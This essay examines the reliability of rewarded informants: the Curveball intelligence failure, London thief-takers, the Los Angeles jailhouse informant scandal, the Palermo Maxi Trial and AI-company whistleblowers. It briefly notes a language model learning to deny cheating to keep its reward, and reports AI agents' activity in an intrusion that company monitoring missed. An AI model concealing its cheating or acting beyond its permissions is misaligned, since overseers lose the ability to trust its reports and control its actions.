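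The BND passed its accounts of these interviews to the DIA but kept the transcripts. Curveball spoke in English and Arabic, the BND wrote in German, and the DIA translated the German into English, so American readers could not tell what the BND had asked him or whether a phrase was his own. BND officials later told the journalists Drogin and Goetz that he had never claimed to have made germ weapons or to have seen anyone else do so. But the Commission reports that he claimed to have been at a production site in 1998 when an accident killed 12 workers. The BND officials had an interest in blaming the Americans for exaggerating, but his story may also have changed in translation.

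The BND told the Americans that Curveball refused to meet them and that he spoke no English. A US Defense Department officer working at the CIA met him once, in May 2000, to look for signs that he had been exposed to a biological agent or vaccinated against one, but the result was inconclusive. The officer noticed that Curveball had a terrible hangover and spoke excellent English, so at least one of the BND's reasons for refusing access was false.

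The DIA could have pressed the BND about Curveball's background and motives, but it made no attempt to check him. Its officers saw themselves as a "conduit" and thought a source was valid if analysts believed his information. The analysts could judge whether his story was consistent and technically possible, but they could not confirm from their desks that he had held the job he described. The Senate Intelligence Committee called the DIA's position a serious lapse, and the Commission agreed.

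### How the doubts disappeared

As the claims moved up through the US government, officials expressed them with growing confidence.

| Date | What US officials said or wrote |
|---|---|
| December 2000 | "Credible reporting from a single source suggests" that Iraq has produced biological agents, but this is unconfirmed |
| October 2001 | Iraq "continues to produce" at least three agents |
| September 2002 | "We know" that Iraq has developed mobile production |
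| October 2002 | "High confidence" that Iraq "has" biological weapons |
| February 2003 | Other sources have corroborated an "eye-witness account" |

The DIA's Curveball reports had ended by September 2001, so the later increase in confidence owed little to new information from him. The October 2002 estimate attributed the mobile laboratories to several sources and described Curveball as "credible". The analysts apparently meant only that his account was technically plausible, but most readers would have taken the word to mean that he was trustworthy.

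The CIA's weapons analysts knew of several reasons to doubt Curveball. In early 2001, the BND described him as "out of control" and could not find him. That year, two foreign services pointed out that photographs of a site he had described showed a wall across the route he said the trailers took. In April 2002, another foreign service told the CIA that much of his information was probably true, but that some of his behaviour was typical of fabricators. The CIA did not tell analysts at other agencies about the difficulties in handling him, and the estimate did not mention them.

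Tyler Drumheller, who headed the CIA's European division, said a BND representative gave him a stronger warning over lunch in the autumn of 2002. The representative told him that Curveball was "crazy", had suffered a nervous breakdown and might be a fabricator, and that the BND would deny this publicly to avoid embarrassment. Drumheller passed the warning on but thought it was "no big deal", because he assumed there was plenty of other evidence. CIA director George Tenet later wrote that the representative denied having called Curveball a fabricator and recalled warning only that the information came from one source and could not be verified.

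On December 19, the deputy director's assistant called a meeting to settle the question. Margaret Henoch, who worked under Drumheller, argued that nobody had properly checked Curveball. She pointed out that his reports had improved while he needed help with resettlement and declined after he received the German equivalent of a green card. A weapons analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed, technically accurate and supported by another source. The assistant sided with the analyst, whom he considered the "master" of the case, even though the analyst's expertise was in the content of the reports and Henoch's objections were about Curveball himself.

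The assistant played down her objections in the summary but noted that the BND might be losing confidence in Curveball. In late January, the CIA's station in Germany warned that nobody had been able to verify his information. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* quotes an e-mail in which a CIA official wrote that "we owe somebody a sentence or two of warning" if a colleague had honest reservations. The newspaper found no evidence that anyone gave such a warning.

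Drumheller said he told the deputy director, John McLaughlin, before Powell's speech that Curveball could be a fabricator. He said he also mentioned problems with the reports to Tenet by telephone the night before the speech. McLaughlin and Tenet denied his account. The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard some doubts, but found that criticism of Curveball became milder when people put it in writing and as it moved up the chain of command. It found no evidence that CIA leaders told Powell about the doubts, though he had spent days trying to remove dubious claims from his speech.

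### The corroborating sources

The CIA believed that three other people had confirmed Curveball's account of mobile production.

| Source | Reports on mobile production | Problem |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball | About 100 | Fabricated |
| Another asylum seeker | 1, in June 2001 | He contradicted it in October 2003 |
| A source linked to the Iraqi National Congress, an exile opposition group | 1, in early 2002 | The DIA marked him as a fabricator in May 2002 |
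| An unidentified person whose account came through a foreign service | 1 | The service would not reveal who it was |

Curveball supplied 100 of the 103 reports, or about 97%. The Americans could not establish whether the unidentified person's account was independent of his.

The Iraqi National Congress source should not have been on the list. When the DIA issued its warning about him, it neither recalled his report nor attached the warning to it. An analyst who opened the report had to remember the separate warning and recognise that it applied to this source. By July 2002, analysts were using his claims again, and the claims then went into the October estimate and Powell's speech. A DIA official who knew of the warning attended two meetings to check the speech, but did not realise that the claims being discussed came from the same man.

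### Circular reporting

In circular reporting, one claim reaches an analyst by two or more routes and appears to have independent support. In simplified form, the routes might be:

- Curveball → BND → DIA → CIA analyst
- Curveball → BND → another allied service → CIA analyst

The analyst receives the claim from two organisations and counts two sources, although both reports originated with Curveball. The second report does not make the claim more likely to be true, just as the copied accusations did not in the earlier calculation. The analyst has to know who the original source was to discover this, but intelligence services often conceal a source's identity to protect him.

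The assistant's summary of the December meeting contained this kind of mistake. It cited the favourable judgement of several foreign services as evidence that Curveball was reliable, but that judgement was about his own reports, which at least two of the services had received. The Commission thought that such sharing of reports helped explain why so many Western services agreed about Iraq's weapons.

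Curveball's claims about biological weapons also influenced judgements about chemical weapons. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the Commission that he and his colleagues had been "drifting" towards the view that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports changed their minds, because they reasoned that a country hiding biological weapons was probably hiding chemical ones too. Confidence in the estimate's chemical finding therefore depended partly on Curveball, although a reader could have taken the chemical and biological findings as two separate signs of Iraqi deception.

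Circular corroboration occurred again after the invasion, when US-led forces found two trailers that resembled the laboratories Curveball had described. The CIA cited them as evidence of a weapons programme, and Curveball, shown photographs, said some components were similar to those in his account. This added no independent support, because the trailers were supposed to confirm his own story. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that the trailers had almost certainly been built to make hydrogen.

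*Iraq's Biowar Labs Mystery Solved* (2006) reports a more speculative example from the bioweapons expert Milton Leitenberg. In 1998, the UN weapons inspector Scott Ritter told Ahmed Chalabi, the leader of the Iraqi National Congress, that he suspected Iraq had mobile laboratories. If Chalabi's group passed this idea to its source, a defector, the defector may have repeated Ritter's guess to Washington as testimony. Nobody has established that this happened. The CIA found no connection between the group and Curveball, so the theory could explain at most the one report from the group's source.

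### The analysts' defence

The analysts had reasons to believe Curveball. His descriptions were detailed and technical, and satellite images showed some of the buildings he described. UN inspectors had found Iraqi military documents that discussed "mobile fermentation". US contractors had replicated his design and reported that it worked. However, the Federation of American Scientists' *How Did U.S. Assess Iraqi Bioweapon Production?* points out that it is unclear what this replication involved.

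This evidence was weaker than it looked. Henoch argued that the images showed only that Curveball had been to the places, and that he could have taken some details from public sources. The contractors had tested a design based on his own description, so their result showed that such a laboratory was possible, not that Iraq had built one. Suppose that 90% of genuine witnesses could describe a workable laboratory and 60% of lying engineers could too. If the analysts had started with even odds that he was genuine, the workable design would have raised the probability only to

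0.90 / (0.90 + 0.60) = 60%.

Iraq's past gave the analysts a better argument. Before the 1991 Gulf War, US intelligence had estimated that Iraq might have made up to 1,000 litres of biological agent. Iraq later admitted to making 30,165 litres. It had also hidden a large nuclear programme, and it obstructed UN inspectors for years. Analysts who had underestimated Iraq before were understandably reluctant to believe its denials.

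The truth would also have been hard to discover. The Iraq Survey Group concluded that Saddam Hussein had destroyed his stocks in the early 1990s but stayed ambiguous about whether he still had them, partly to deter Iran. Only a handful of officials knew they were gone. When he told his senior officers in late 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, many were surprised, and some still believed he was holding chemical weapons in reserve.

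The Commission accepted that it was reasonable to suspect Iraq, but criticised the analysts for becoming so sure of this suspicion that almost nothing could count against it. When photographs showed the wall, they speculated that Iraq had built a temporary structure to fool satellites. One CIA memorandum cited years of fruitless searches by inspectors as a sign that the laboratories were "well hidden". Several human sources said before the war that Iraq had no banned weapons, but intelligence officers tended to dismiss such reports as disinformation. In 12 years, the agencies did not produce a single analysis of whether Saddam might have destroyed his weapons.

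The Senate Intelligence Committee's report of July 2004 also found that the estimate's main judgements were "either overstated, or were not supported by" the underlying intelligence (Kerr, 2004, *Iraq Intelligence Failures*). The analysts told the Commission that political pressure had not changed their conclusions, and the Commission found no evidence that it had. But some analysts described managers who rewarded agreement with the prevailing view and discouraged dissent.

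### What exposed him

In the summer of 2003, US analysts went to Iraq and began checking Curveball's account with the people he had mentioned. Those he had named as members of the programme denied knowing anything about it, and its supposed designers had never heard of him. His former supervisors, friends and relatives said he had lost his government job in 1995, the year he claimed his office had started the programme. Relatives also said he had been abroad at the time of the supposed accident in 1998, and travel records confirmed his absence in January 2004.

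Most of this evidence would have been very hard to obtain before the invasion, but the photographs of the wall had been available since 2001. When the CIA finally questioned Curveball in March 2004, he could not explain the wall. The CIA and the DIA then withdrew all his reports, with the CIA formally doing so in May 2004, more than a year after the invasion.

The delay was partly due to managers who did not want to disown Curveball too early. They were waiting for the Iraq Survey Group to finish its work and for a chance to question him, and their own analysts still disagreed. But they also discouraged people from pursuing the error. In late 2003, one analyst argued that Curveball was a fabricator. The analyst's office director accused him of "making waves", and the analyst later had to leave the unit.

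### Changes to source checking

By March 2005, when the Commission reported, the DIA had begun to reissue fabricators' old reports with the warning attached. The CIA's director was working on a similar system for all the agencies. Such a system would have helped with the Iraqi National Congress source, whom the DIA had already identified as a fabricator. It would not have stopped Curveball's reports before the war, because no agency had formally declared him a fabricator.

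Other changes were more relevant to Curveball's case. In September 2004, the CIA introduced fuller descriptions of sources, which should make it easier to tell whether several reports come from one person. The body that produces National Intelligence Estimates began requiring each collecting agency to review and verify the reliability of its sources. It also involved the officers who handle sources from the start, so that someone like Drumheller could learn how much an estimate depended on a source he doubted.

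These rules still depend on an agency's willingness to investigate its own source, and the DIA had not considered that its job in Curveball's case. The rules also cannot force a foreign service to grant access to its sources. The Commission also found that the agencies had no electronic way to trace which sources had been used in a finished paper or briefing. An agency that discovered a fabricator could therefore withdraw his reports without knowing which officials had already relied on them.

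## Rewarded informants in criminal courts

Curveball apparently invented his laboratories in the hope of asylum. Police and prosecutors make similar deals with informants, offering money, a shorter sentence or freedom for evidence against someone else. Courts have had trouble with such informants for centuries and now test them more formally than emperors or intelligence services did. They adopted many of these tests after a scandal.

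### The thief-takers

Eighteenth-century England had no professional police force, and victims often preferred not to prosecute. In 1692 Parliament offered a £40 reward to people who caught a highway robber and saw the case through to a conviction. It later extended the offer to burglary and some other crimes. For most of the period from 1720 to 1752, the Crown added £100 for street robberies in and around London. Clayton and Shoemaker (2022), in *Blood Money and the Bloody Code*, estimate that an artisan's family spent about £40 a year. Judges usually split a reward among several people, but even a typical share of the £100, about £8, equalled about a fifth of that family's yearly spending.

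Witnesses received nothing if the jury convicted on a lesser charge instead of the full offence, which carried a death sentence. Londoners came to call the rewards "blood money". US programmes that reward corporate whistleblowers also pay only if a case succeeds.

The rewards increased prosecutions. London's main criminal court, the Old Bailey, tried over two-thirds more people for highway robbery when the Crown offered the £100 reward than in the surrounding periods. Between 1720 and 1751, it found 52.8% of those accused of highway robbery guilty of the full offence, compared with 32.6% for all offences. We can't tell from these figures how many of the extra defendants were guilty. The Crown offered the £100 when it believed robbery was rising, so there may have been more robbers to catch. The money may also have persuaded honest victims to come forward, as Parliament had intended.

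Thief-takers, who caught criminals for money, often had contacts among thieves, and a few of them earned rewards by inventing or staging crimes and accusing innocent men. London Lives, a history of the city's poor, describes how Stephen McDaniel's gang accused Joshua Kidden of robbing Mary Jones, their accomplice. Kidden insisted he was innocent, and even the prison chaplain believed him, but the authorities hanged him on February 4, 1754.

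That summer, the gang accused Peter Kelly and John Ellis of a robbery in Kent. According to his own narrative, Joseph Cox, a local high constable, had secretly detained the gang's go-between and then seized the accusers. *Thief-taking and thief-making in Deptford* (carolineld, 2009) recounts that the court had already condemned Kelly and Ellis, but they were reprieved once the plot came out. By then the accusers had told their story in court, and Cox could compare it with what the go-between had told him.

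In 1756 the Old Bailey convicted McDaniel and three others of conspiracy, and then convicted McDaniel, Jones and another gang member of murdering Kidden through perjury. They did not hang, perhaps because lawyers doubted that perjury could count as murder, or because officials feared what the gang could reveal about them.

Historians disagree about how common such frauds were. Ruth Paley thinks corruption was endemic among thief-takers, while Clayton and Shoemaker found little evidence of it outside a few scandals. They identified 485 people who shared rewards in 28 court sessions between 1728 and 1733, and 91.5% of them appeared in only one session, which suggests few made a living from rewards. However, a successful frame-up would look like an honest prosecution in the payment records.

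### Leslie White's demonstration

A jailhouse informant is a prisoner who claims that another prisoner confessed to him. In the Los Angeles County jails of the 1980s, the most valuable reward for informants was early release. The jails held between 50 and 100 informants at any time, according to the Los Angeles Times (1989). Prosecutors believed they had a good way to check informants' claims. They reasoned that if an informant knew details that only the police and the criminal could know, he must have heard them from the criminal.

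In October 1988, a veteran informant named Leslie Vernon White showed sheriff's detectives that he could fake a confession from a murder suspect he had never met. The detectives gave him the suspect's last name. White used a jail telephone, posed as a law enforcement official and got real officials to tell him about the case. Within an hour he had learned enough to fake the confession, the Los Angeles Times (1988) reported. He also created a false record that he and the suspect had briefly shared a cell.

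This was circular reporting, as in the Curveball case, because the details went from the authorities to White and back again. The false cell record was arguably worse than the false confession, because an investigator checking whether the two men had ever met would have looked in the jail's records and found apparent corroboration.

White's account of his own lies also changed. The Los Angeles Times' *Informant Switches to the Defense* reports that he claimed to have given information in about 150 cases over a decade and lied in three-quarters of them. He said he had lied under oath in three of the 16 cases in which he testified, but later told the newspaper that he had committed perjury 12 times. If each perjury was in a different one of those cases, the share in which he admitted lying under oath rose from 19% to 75%. White was then appearing as an expert witness on false confessions, so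 he may have had a reason to exaggerate, but he also risked prosecution for whatever he admitted.

### The grand jury report

Defence lawyers asked for an investigation, and a county grand jury, a panel of citizens that can question witnesses under oath, investigated for a year. The Los Angeles Times' *Grand Jury Criticizes D.A. on Informants* (1990) describes its 153-page report. The grand jury heard 120 witnesses, including six informants, five of whom admitted to perjury or to giving the authorities false information. It concluded that the district attorney's office had deliberately declined to stop the misuse of informants, who had testified in 150 to 250 cases between 1979 and 1988. It also criticised the Sheriff's Department for placing defendants in cellblocks with known informants.

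Some informants said that officials had encouraged them to lie, sometimes by leaving them alone with investigative reports on another prisoner. The grand jury could not decide whether to believe them. It pointed out that if the informants were lying, prosecutors had relied on shameless perjurers, and if they were telling the truth, officials had committed serious misconduct.

The informants had little reason to fear punishment. The district attorney's office had never prosecuted one for perjury, so an informant whose lie failed usually lost only the reward he had hoped for (F was zero in the formula for random checks). The grand jury thought that some prosecutions would have been a substantial deterrent.

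The state attorney general's office later charged two informants, including White, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Man Who Showed How to Fake Confessions Indicted for Perjury*. The grand jury had asked for perjury prosecutions, but White himself had exposed how informants faked confessions. Other informants could reasonably conclude that admitting past lies was riskier than staying silent, just as a language model learns to deny cheating if admitting it means losing the reward for its answer.

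### Cross-examination

Until 1732, a person accused of a serious crime at the Old Bailey could not have a lawyer question the witnesses. Judges changed this partly because of John Waller, who had repeatedly accused innocent men of robbery to collect the reward. London Lives describes how more defence lawyers began to appear in 1744, during a wave of robbery trials brought by thief-takers. They asked witnesses about the money, and one lawyer asked a woman who said she had been robbed whether she was testifying "for the sake of the great reward".

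Records clearly show a defence lawyer in 20 highway robbery trials between 1744 and 1748, and 14 of these (70%) ended in acquittal. Without a lawyer, the acquittal rate was 42%. Twenty trials is a small sample, and defendants who could afford a lawyer may have had stronger cases. But some thief-takers did badly under questioning. Alexander Forfar accused Ann Collier of assaulting and robbing him, and his assistant testified that Forfar had wanted her convicted for the money. The two men seem to have fallen out after Forfar quarrelled with his fellow thief-takers over how to share earlier rewards.

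Cross-examination can reveal contradictions and motives, but the lawyer needs to know what to ask about. A defence lawyer who did not know how White gathered information could have questioned him for hours about the details of a murder, and White might have answered correctly because he had got those details from the police.

### Disclosure of deals

In the United States, the prosecution must tell the defence what it has promised a witness. The leading case is *Giglio v. United States* (1972). The only witness who connected John Giglio with a forgery scheme was a bank teller who had taken part in it. One prosecutor had promised the teller that he would not face charges if he testified. The trial prosecutor did not know this and told the jury that nobody had made any promise. The Supreme Court ordered a new trial and treated the promise as the government's, even though the trial prosecutor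 had not known about it.

The rule lets jurors judge what a witness stands to gain if there is a promise of a reward to disclose. In Los Angeles, informants often received their rewards after the trial, so the jurors did not hear about them. An experienced informant could expect a reward without being promised one, and would have had much the same reason to lie as an informant who had been promised one.

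Prosecutors may also fail to disclose information they hold. The Orange County Grand Jury (2017) spent more than 3,500 hours investigating informants in the county and found disclosure violations in only a small number of cases. HuffPost reported that this contradicted several court rulings. An appeals court had just agreed that the district attorney's office had improperly withheld records about an informant in the murder trial of Henry Rodriguez, who had spent 18 years in prison. His lawyer said the grand jury had never contacted him. A count of known violations will miss some successful ones, because the defence cannot complain about a record it does not know exists.

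Even when jurors are told that a witness has a deal, they may not make much use of the information. Neuschatz and colleagues (2008) had mock jurors read a trial transcript in which an accomplice, a jailhouse informant or a member of the community testified that the defendant had confessed, or a version without such testimony. The testimony led to more guilty verdicts, but in two experiments it made no difference whether the transcript said that the witness had received an incentive to testify. This does not contradict the evidence from the Old Bailey, because reading a transcript is much less vivid than watching a lawyer attack a witness, but it suggests that merely telling jurors about a deal is a weak safeguard.

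### Corroboration

Corroboration rules require other evidence to support a witness's testimony, so they do not rely on jurors to recognise a liar. In December 1744, Old Bailey defendants began to win acquittals when the only evidence against them came from an accomplice. An accomplice is an especially dangerous witness because he can describe the crime accurately and change only the name of the person who committed it with him. California has long required separate evidence connecting the defendant with the crime before a court can convict on an accomplice's testimony.

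For many years, California did not apply this rule to jailhouse informants. In 1984 its Supreme Court reasoned that they had no "direct, compelling motive" to lie. The Los Angeles grand jury cited that reasoning as an example of how little the courts knew. According to the California Commission on the Fair Administration of Justice's *Informant Testimony Report*, the Los Angeles district attorney's office required "strong corroborative evidence" before using such a witness after the scandal, and no longer accepted knowledge of supposedly secret details of the crime as enough.

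Since 2012, California law has required corroboration of testimony from in-custody informants. The supporting evidence must connect the defendant with the crime, so proof that a murder happened as the informant described is not enough. A second in-custody informant cannot supply the corroboration unless the side calling him shows that the two have not communicated about their testimony. This rule guards against informants copying each other, but two who never met could still have learned the same details from the police. California courts have also accepted fairly slight corroboration in accomplice cases.

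### Testing a tip

Police need less evidence for a search than a court needs for a conviction. In 1978, police in Bloomingdale, Illinois, received an anonymous letter about a couple, Lance and Sue Gates. The writer claimed that they sold drugs, and that Sue would soon drive to Florida and Lance would fly there and drive the car back with drugs in the trunk. Police confirmed that he flew to Florida and set off north by car the next morning. They got a warrant and found marijuana in the car and the couple's house.

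In *Illinois v. Gates* (1983), the Supreme Court approved the search. Under the earlier, stricter test, judges had separately assessed how the informant knew and whether he was truthful. The Court had them weigh all the circumstances together instead. The letter was useful because it predicted what the couple would do. A stranger could have learned where they lived, but was much less likely to know their travel plans.

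However, the police had confirmed only the travel, which was legal. They had also found an error, because the writer said Sue would fly home but she was in the car with Lance. Like the satellite images of the buildings Curveball described, the confirmed details showed that the source knew something, but not that the main accusation was true. Such partial confirmation is more acceptable for a search than for a conviction because the search itself tests the accusation. If the tip is false, the police have wrongly searched someone's home, which is serious but much less harmful than a wrongful conviction.

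### A register of informants

By his own count, White gave information in about 15 cases a year. A prosecutor who saw all of them would have wondered why so many people confided in him, but in any single case he could have seemed like a prisoner who happened to hear something.

From 1986, prosecutors in Los Angeles asked their managers for a central index of informants that would record each informant's offers to testify and reliability. The managers refused because they were concerned that they might have to show it to the defence. One manager testified that the index could reveal the Sheriff's Department's practice of planting informants next to suspects when the evidence was thin. The department denied doing this. The Supreme Court had repeatedly ruled that officials may not use informants to "deliberately elicit" confessions from people already charged (Los Angeles Times, 1990), so an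 index could have shown that some of the confessions were inadmissible.

The Los Angeles Times' *D.A.'s Office Rated Key Informant Case* (1988) reported that senior officials had long considered White unreliable, but the district attorney's office continued to use him. After the scandal, the office set up a central index and required a committee to approve each jailhouse informant.

The Los Angeles Times' *Limited use of jail informants urged* reports that in 2006 a senior Los Angeles prosecutor and a lawyer who worked for convicted prisoners both said the prosecutor's office had dramatically reduced its use of jailhouse informants. Their agreement is fairly good evidence of the reduction, since the two would normally have opposite motives when describing the office's record. ProPublica's *30 Years of Jailhouse Snitch Scandals* concludes that the limited reforms elsewhere in the country have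 yet to prove effective.

### How often informants lie

ProPublica counts more than 140 people exonerated since 1966 in US murder cases involving jailhouse informants. In 2004, the Center on Wrongful Convictions at Northwestern University examined the cases of 111 people sentenced to death in the US since the 1970s and later cleared, and found that witnesses with an incentive to lie had contributed to 51 of the convictions (46%). The law professor Brandon Garrett studied the first 250 people cleared by DNA tests and found informant testimony in 52 of their cases (21%). Most of Garrett's cases were rapes, in which the victim can usually testify. Prosecutors rely more on informants in murder cases, perhaps because they can't call the victim.

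These percentages are shares of known wrongful convictions, so they do not measure how often informants lie. An informant who truthfully reports a guilty man's confession does not produce an exoneration, and so is not counted. Suppose that informants testify in 1,000 murder trials. If they lie in 50 of them and half of those lies eventually lead to an exoneration, there will be 25 exonerations. If they lie in 500 but only 5% of the lies lead to an exoneration, there will also be 25. The same number of exonerations is therefore compatible with a lying rate of 5% or 50%.

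Experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what happened. Swanner, Beike and Cole (2010) staged a computer crash in two studies with 332 students. In the second study, a student's partner, who was working for the researchers, either admitted or denied causing the crash. The researchers then asked the student to state that the partner had confessed. An incentive made students more likely to do so only when the partner had denied it, so it produced more false reports but no more true ones. Torture in the Qing sorcery scare had a similar weakness.

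The experiment is good evidence that incentives can cause false testimony, but it cannot show how many real informants would lie. A student who blames someone for a computer crash risks little and does not expect to send anyone to prison. Some real witnesses also stay silent out of fear or loyalty, and a reward could persuade them to tell the truth.

### The Palermo Maxi Trial

Informants with strong motives were also central to the Maxi Trial of the Sicilian Mafia, which ran in Palermo from February 1986 to December 1987. Dovizio (2026) credits Tommaso Buscetta and other defectors with a decisive role. The court convicted well over 300 people and acquitted 114. After mixed results in the lower appeal court, Italy's highest court largely confirmed the convictions on January 30, 1992.

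Buscetta began talking to the investigating magistrate Giovanni Falcone in 1984. He was hardly impartial, since he had belonged to the losing side in a Mafia war and the winners had killed members of his family. Salvatore Contorno, the other main defector, came from the same side and reportedly agreed to cooperate only after Buscetta had. The case would have been weak if it had rested on agreement between the two men's accounts.

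But the magistrates also had older accounts. Mazzenzana's *Il maxiprocesso di Palermo* presents extracts from the order that sent the defendants to trial, which drew on Leonardo Vitale and Giuseppe Di Cristina. Vitale, a Mafia member, had confessed to the police in 1973 after a religious crisis, but the courts judged him mentally ill and acquitted most of the people he had named. Di Cristina, a Mafia boss, had talked to the police in 1978, shortly before his murder. Neither man could have copied Buscetta, who began to cooperate years later. When Buscetta described the same organisation, all three accounts became more valuable as evidence.

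White obtained facts from the authorities and gave them back as a confession, whereas Buscetta told the authorities much that they had not known about how the Mafia was organised and governed. "Before Buscetta we didn't even know the mafia's real name," prosecutors say in Stille (1996), *Excellent Cadavers*. Buscetta could not have learned this from a police file, and the magistrates could check his account by looking for evidence that would exist if he was right.

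Some of that evidence came from financial and ballistic investigations rather than from defectors. A 1982 law had made membership of a mafia organisation a crime and given investigators greater powers to examine suspects' finances, and the magistrates traced money through bank records. Ballistic tests linked a single Kalashnikov rifle to several murders, including that of Palermo's prefect, Carlo Alberto dalla Chiesa, in 1982. This evidence could not show everything the defectors claimed, but it did not depend on witnesses with a stake in the outcome of the Mafia war.

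Falcone was also willing to prosecute an informant who lied. In 1989 the prisoner Giuseppe Pellegriti told him that the politician Salvo Lima had ordered the murder of Sicily's regional president. Falcone investigated, concluded that the story was false and charged Pellegriti with slander. A Mafia defector therefore faced a penalty for a false accusation, even against someone many people were ready to suspect. No informant in Los Angeles had faced such a penalty by the time the grand jury reported.

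Italy's use of defectors did not always work so well. In 1985 a court in Naples sentenced Enzo Tortora, a popular television presenter, to ten years in prison after several defectors from the Camorra, the Neapolitan mafia, linked him to drug dealing. An appeal court cleared him the following year. The number of accusers had made the case look strong, but later accusers could have learned of the accusation from newspapers or from each other. Italy's 1989 code of criminal procedure requires courts to assess an accomplice's statements together with other evidence that confirms their reliability.

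Even Buscetta's testimony had a large gap. He avoided discussing the Mafia's links with politicians until 1992, after the Mafia had murdered Falcone and his colleague Paolo Borsellino. He then named Lima, according to l'Unità's *Buscetta torna a parlare e stavolta parla di politici* (1992). The magistrates could check his statements against bank records and older confessions, but they could not learn from these what else he knew. Contorno might not have revealed the gap either, because he ranked lower in the Mafia and may have known much less about its political connections.

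## Whistleblowers inside AI companies

Unlike the magistrates in Palermo, who could examine bank records without the Mafia's consent, people outside an AI company usually see only the logs that the company keeps and agrees to share. METR, for example, could study only the transcripts of the Hugging Face intrusion that OpenAI gave it. A whistleblower, an informant who belongs to the organisation they report on, can reveal what such logs leave out.

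An agent's logs cannot show what managers knew, or that a planned test was skipped, because a skipped test leaves no log. Months before the intrusion, two OpenAI employees e-mailed executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing, according to *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security*, a New York Times report syndicated in DT Next. The executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so the models could be released on time. The employees said that no extra security measures followed. An OpenAI spokesman told the Times that the company took such concerns seriously and had internal channels for them.

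*OpenAI says it could have reacted sooner to prevent AI hack* (Metz and Stone) describes an August report in which OpenAI conceded that "some early signals" could have led to a faster response. Those signals came from the agents' activity. According to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives later complained that OpenAI had also left the employees' warnings out of an August 31 reply to Congress. The omission matters because the remedy depends on what went wrong. Better training could help responders who misjudged an alert, but executives who knew that monitoring was poor and chose to continue would need supervision themselves.

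Staff can also reveal research that a company has decided not to publish. Landymore's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Saying Company Is Hiding the Truth* describes a Wired report that OpenAI had become more guarded about research showing that AI could harm the economy, and that at least two members of its economic research team had left over this. Wired relied on four sources, most of whom readers cannot identify. A dispute over what to publish may also look like censorship to the researcher who loses it.

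Even a state with legal powers to demand documents may need insiders, because investigators can demand a document only if they have some idea that it exists, and employees can tell them what to ask for. California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, alleging that it had endangered the public by testing dangerous models without adequate safeguards. According to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026), the attorney general's office said OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions about the incidents, and the office asked anyone with relevant information to come forward.

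### How organisations discover fraud

The best-known figures on the value of tips come from the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for fraud investigators. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026) covers 2,402 cases in which people defrauded the organisations they worked for. In 43% of them, a tip first exposed the fraud. Internal audits exposed 15%, reviews by management 13%, automated monitoring of transactions 3% and confessions 1%. Employees supplied 55% of the tips, so employees' tips exposed about

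0.43 × 0.55 ≈ 24%

of the frauds, more than internal audits did.

Organisations with a hotline or other formal way to report lost a median of $100,000 to fraud and took a median of 11 months to discover it, compared with $150,000 and 17 months for organisations without one. The hotline may not explain the whole difference, since an organisation that has one probably has other good controls too.

These figures cover only frauds that were discovered, so they can't show how many went unnoticed or how often an employee who knew of one stayed silent. The association asked each examiner about the largest case they had investigated between January 2024 and September 2025, and counted only completed investigations that had identified a likely culprit. It could use 2,402 of the 10,276 responses. The share of frauds exposed by tips also varies by region, from 36% in the United States and Canada to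 54% in Latin America and the Caribbean. A table of losses in the same publication lists 341 tips among 1,044 cases, or 33%, so the headline figure is best treated as approximate.

It is uncertain how well this applies to AI companies. They record far more of their agents' work than most firms record of their employees', so automated monitoring could expose a larger share of misconduct. But customers and suppliers, who provided about a third of the fraud tips, would rarely notice that a company had skipped a safety test, so employees may be almost the only source of tips about that kind of problem.

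### Exit agreements and the "Right to Warn"

In May 2024, news broke that OpenAI was pressing departing employees to sign agreements that indefinitely barred them from criticising the company, even on the basis of public facts. Those who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. *Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) says that OpenAI quickly apologised and promised not to enforce the terms. One researcher, Daniel Kokotajlo, had already said he gave up his equity to stay free to criticise the company, according to Transformer's *OpenAI is haemorrhaging safety talent*.

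A few weeks later, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about serious risks from AI. They asked companies to stop using such agreements, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. The letter argued mainly that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried the signatories involved nothing illegal.

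Bullock and Arnold, who favour stronger protection, illustrate the gap with an invented company. Its tests show that a new model can carry out devastating cyberattacks. The company adds safeguards that its staff believe are easy to get around, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. It is unclear whether any of this would be illegal, so an employee who reported it to the government might have no remedy if the company fired her.

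### Where employees can report

Since then, California and the European Union have created protections specifically for AI workers, and a group of US senators has proposed others. New York has asked for tips under its existing powers.

| Route | Who may report | What they may report | To whom | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Employees of frontier developers whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the Act | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a manager, or a colleague with power to investigate or correct the problem | A ban on retaliation and on contracts that prevent such reports |
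| The EU AI Office's channel, open since November 2025 | People with a professional connection to a company that provides AI models | Suspected breaches of the AI Act | The AI Office | Anonymity if they want it; since August 2, 2026, also the EU's general ban on retaliation |
| The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a bill introduced in May 2025 | Current and former employees | Lawbreaking, a substantial and specific danger, or a security flaw that could let outsiders steal a model | Government officials, or people inside the company | A ban on retaliation that no contract could waive |
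| New York's call for tips, September 2026 | Workers who know of unsafe or illegal conduct at AI companies | That conduct | The state attorney general, through a secure portal | Confidentiality, and the state's existing whistleblower law |

SB 53 sets a high threshold for catastrophic risk. Ganz and Koch (2026) explain in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that the risk must be a foreseeable one of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than a billion dollars in damage, and must arise in one of several ways the Act lists. They would prefer to leave the possible causes open, because a new technology may do harm in ways legislators did not foresee.

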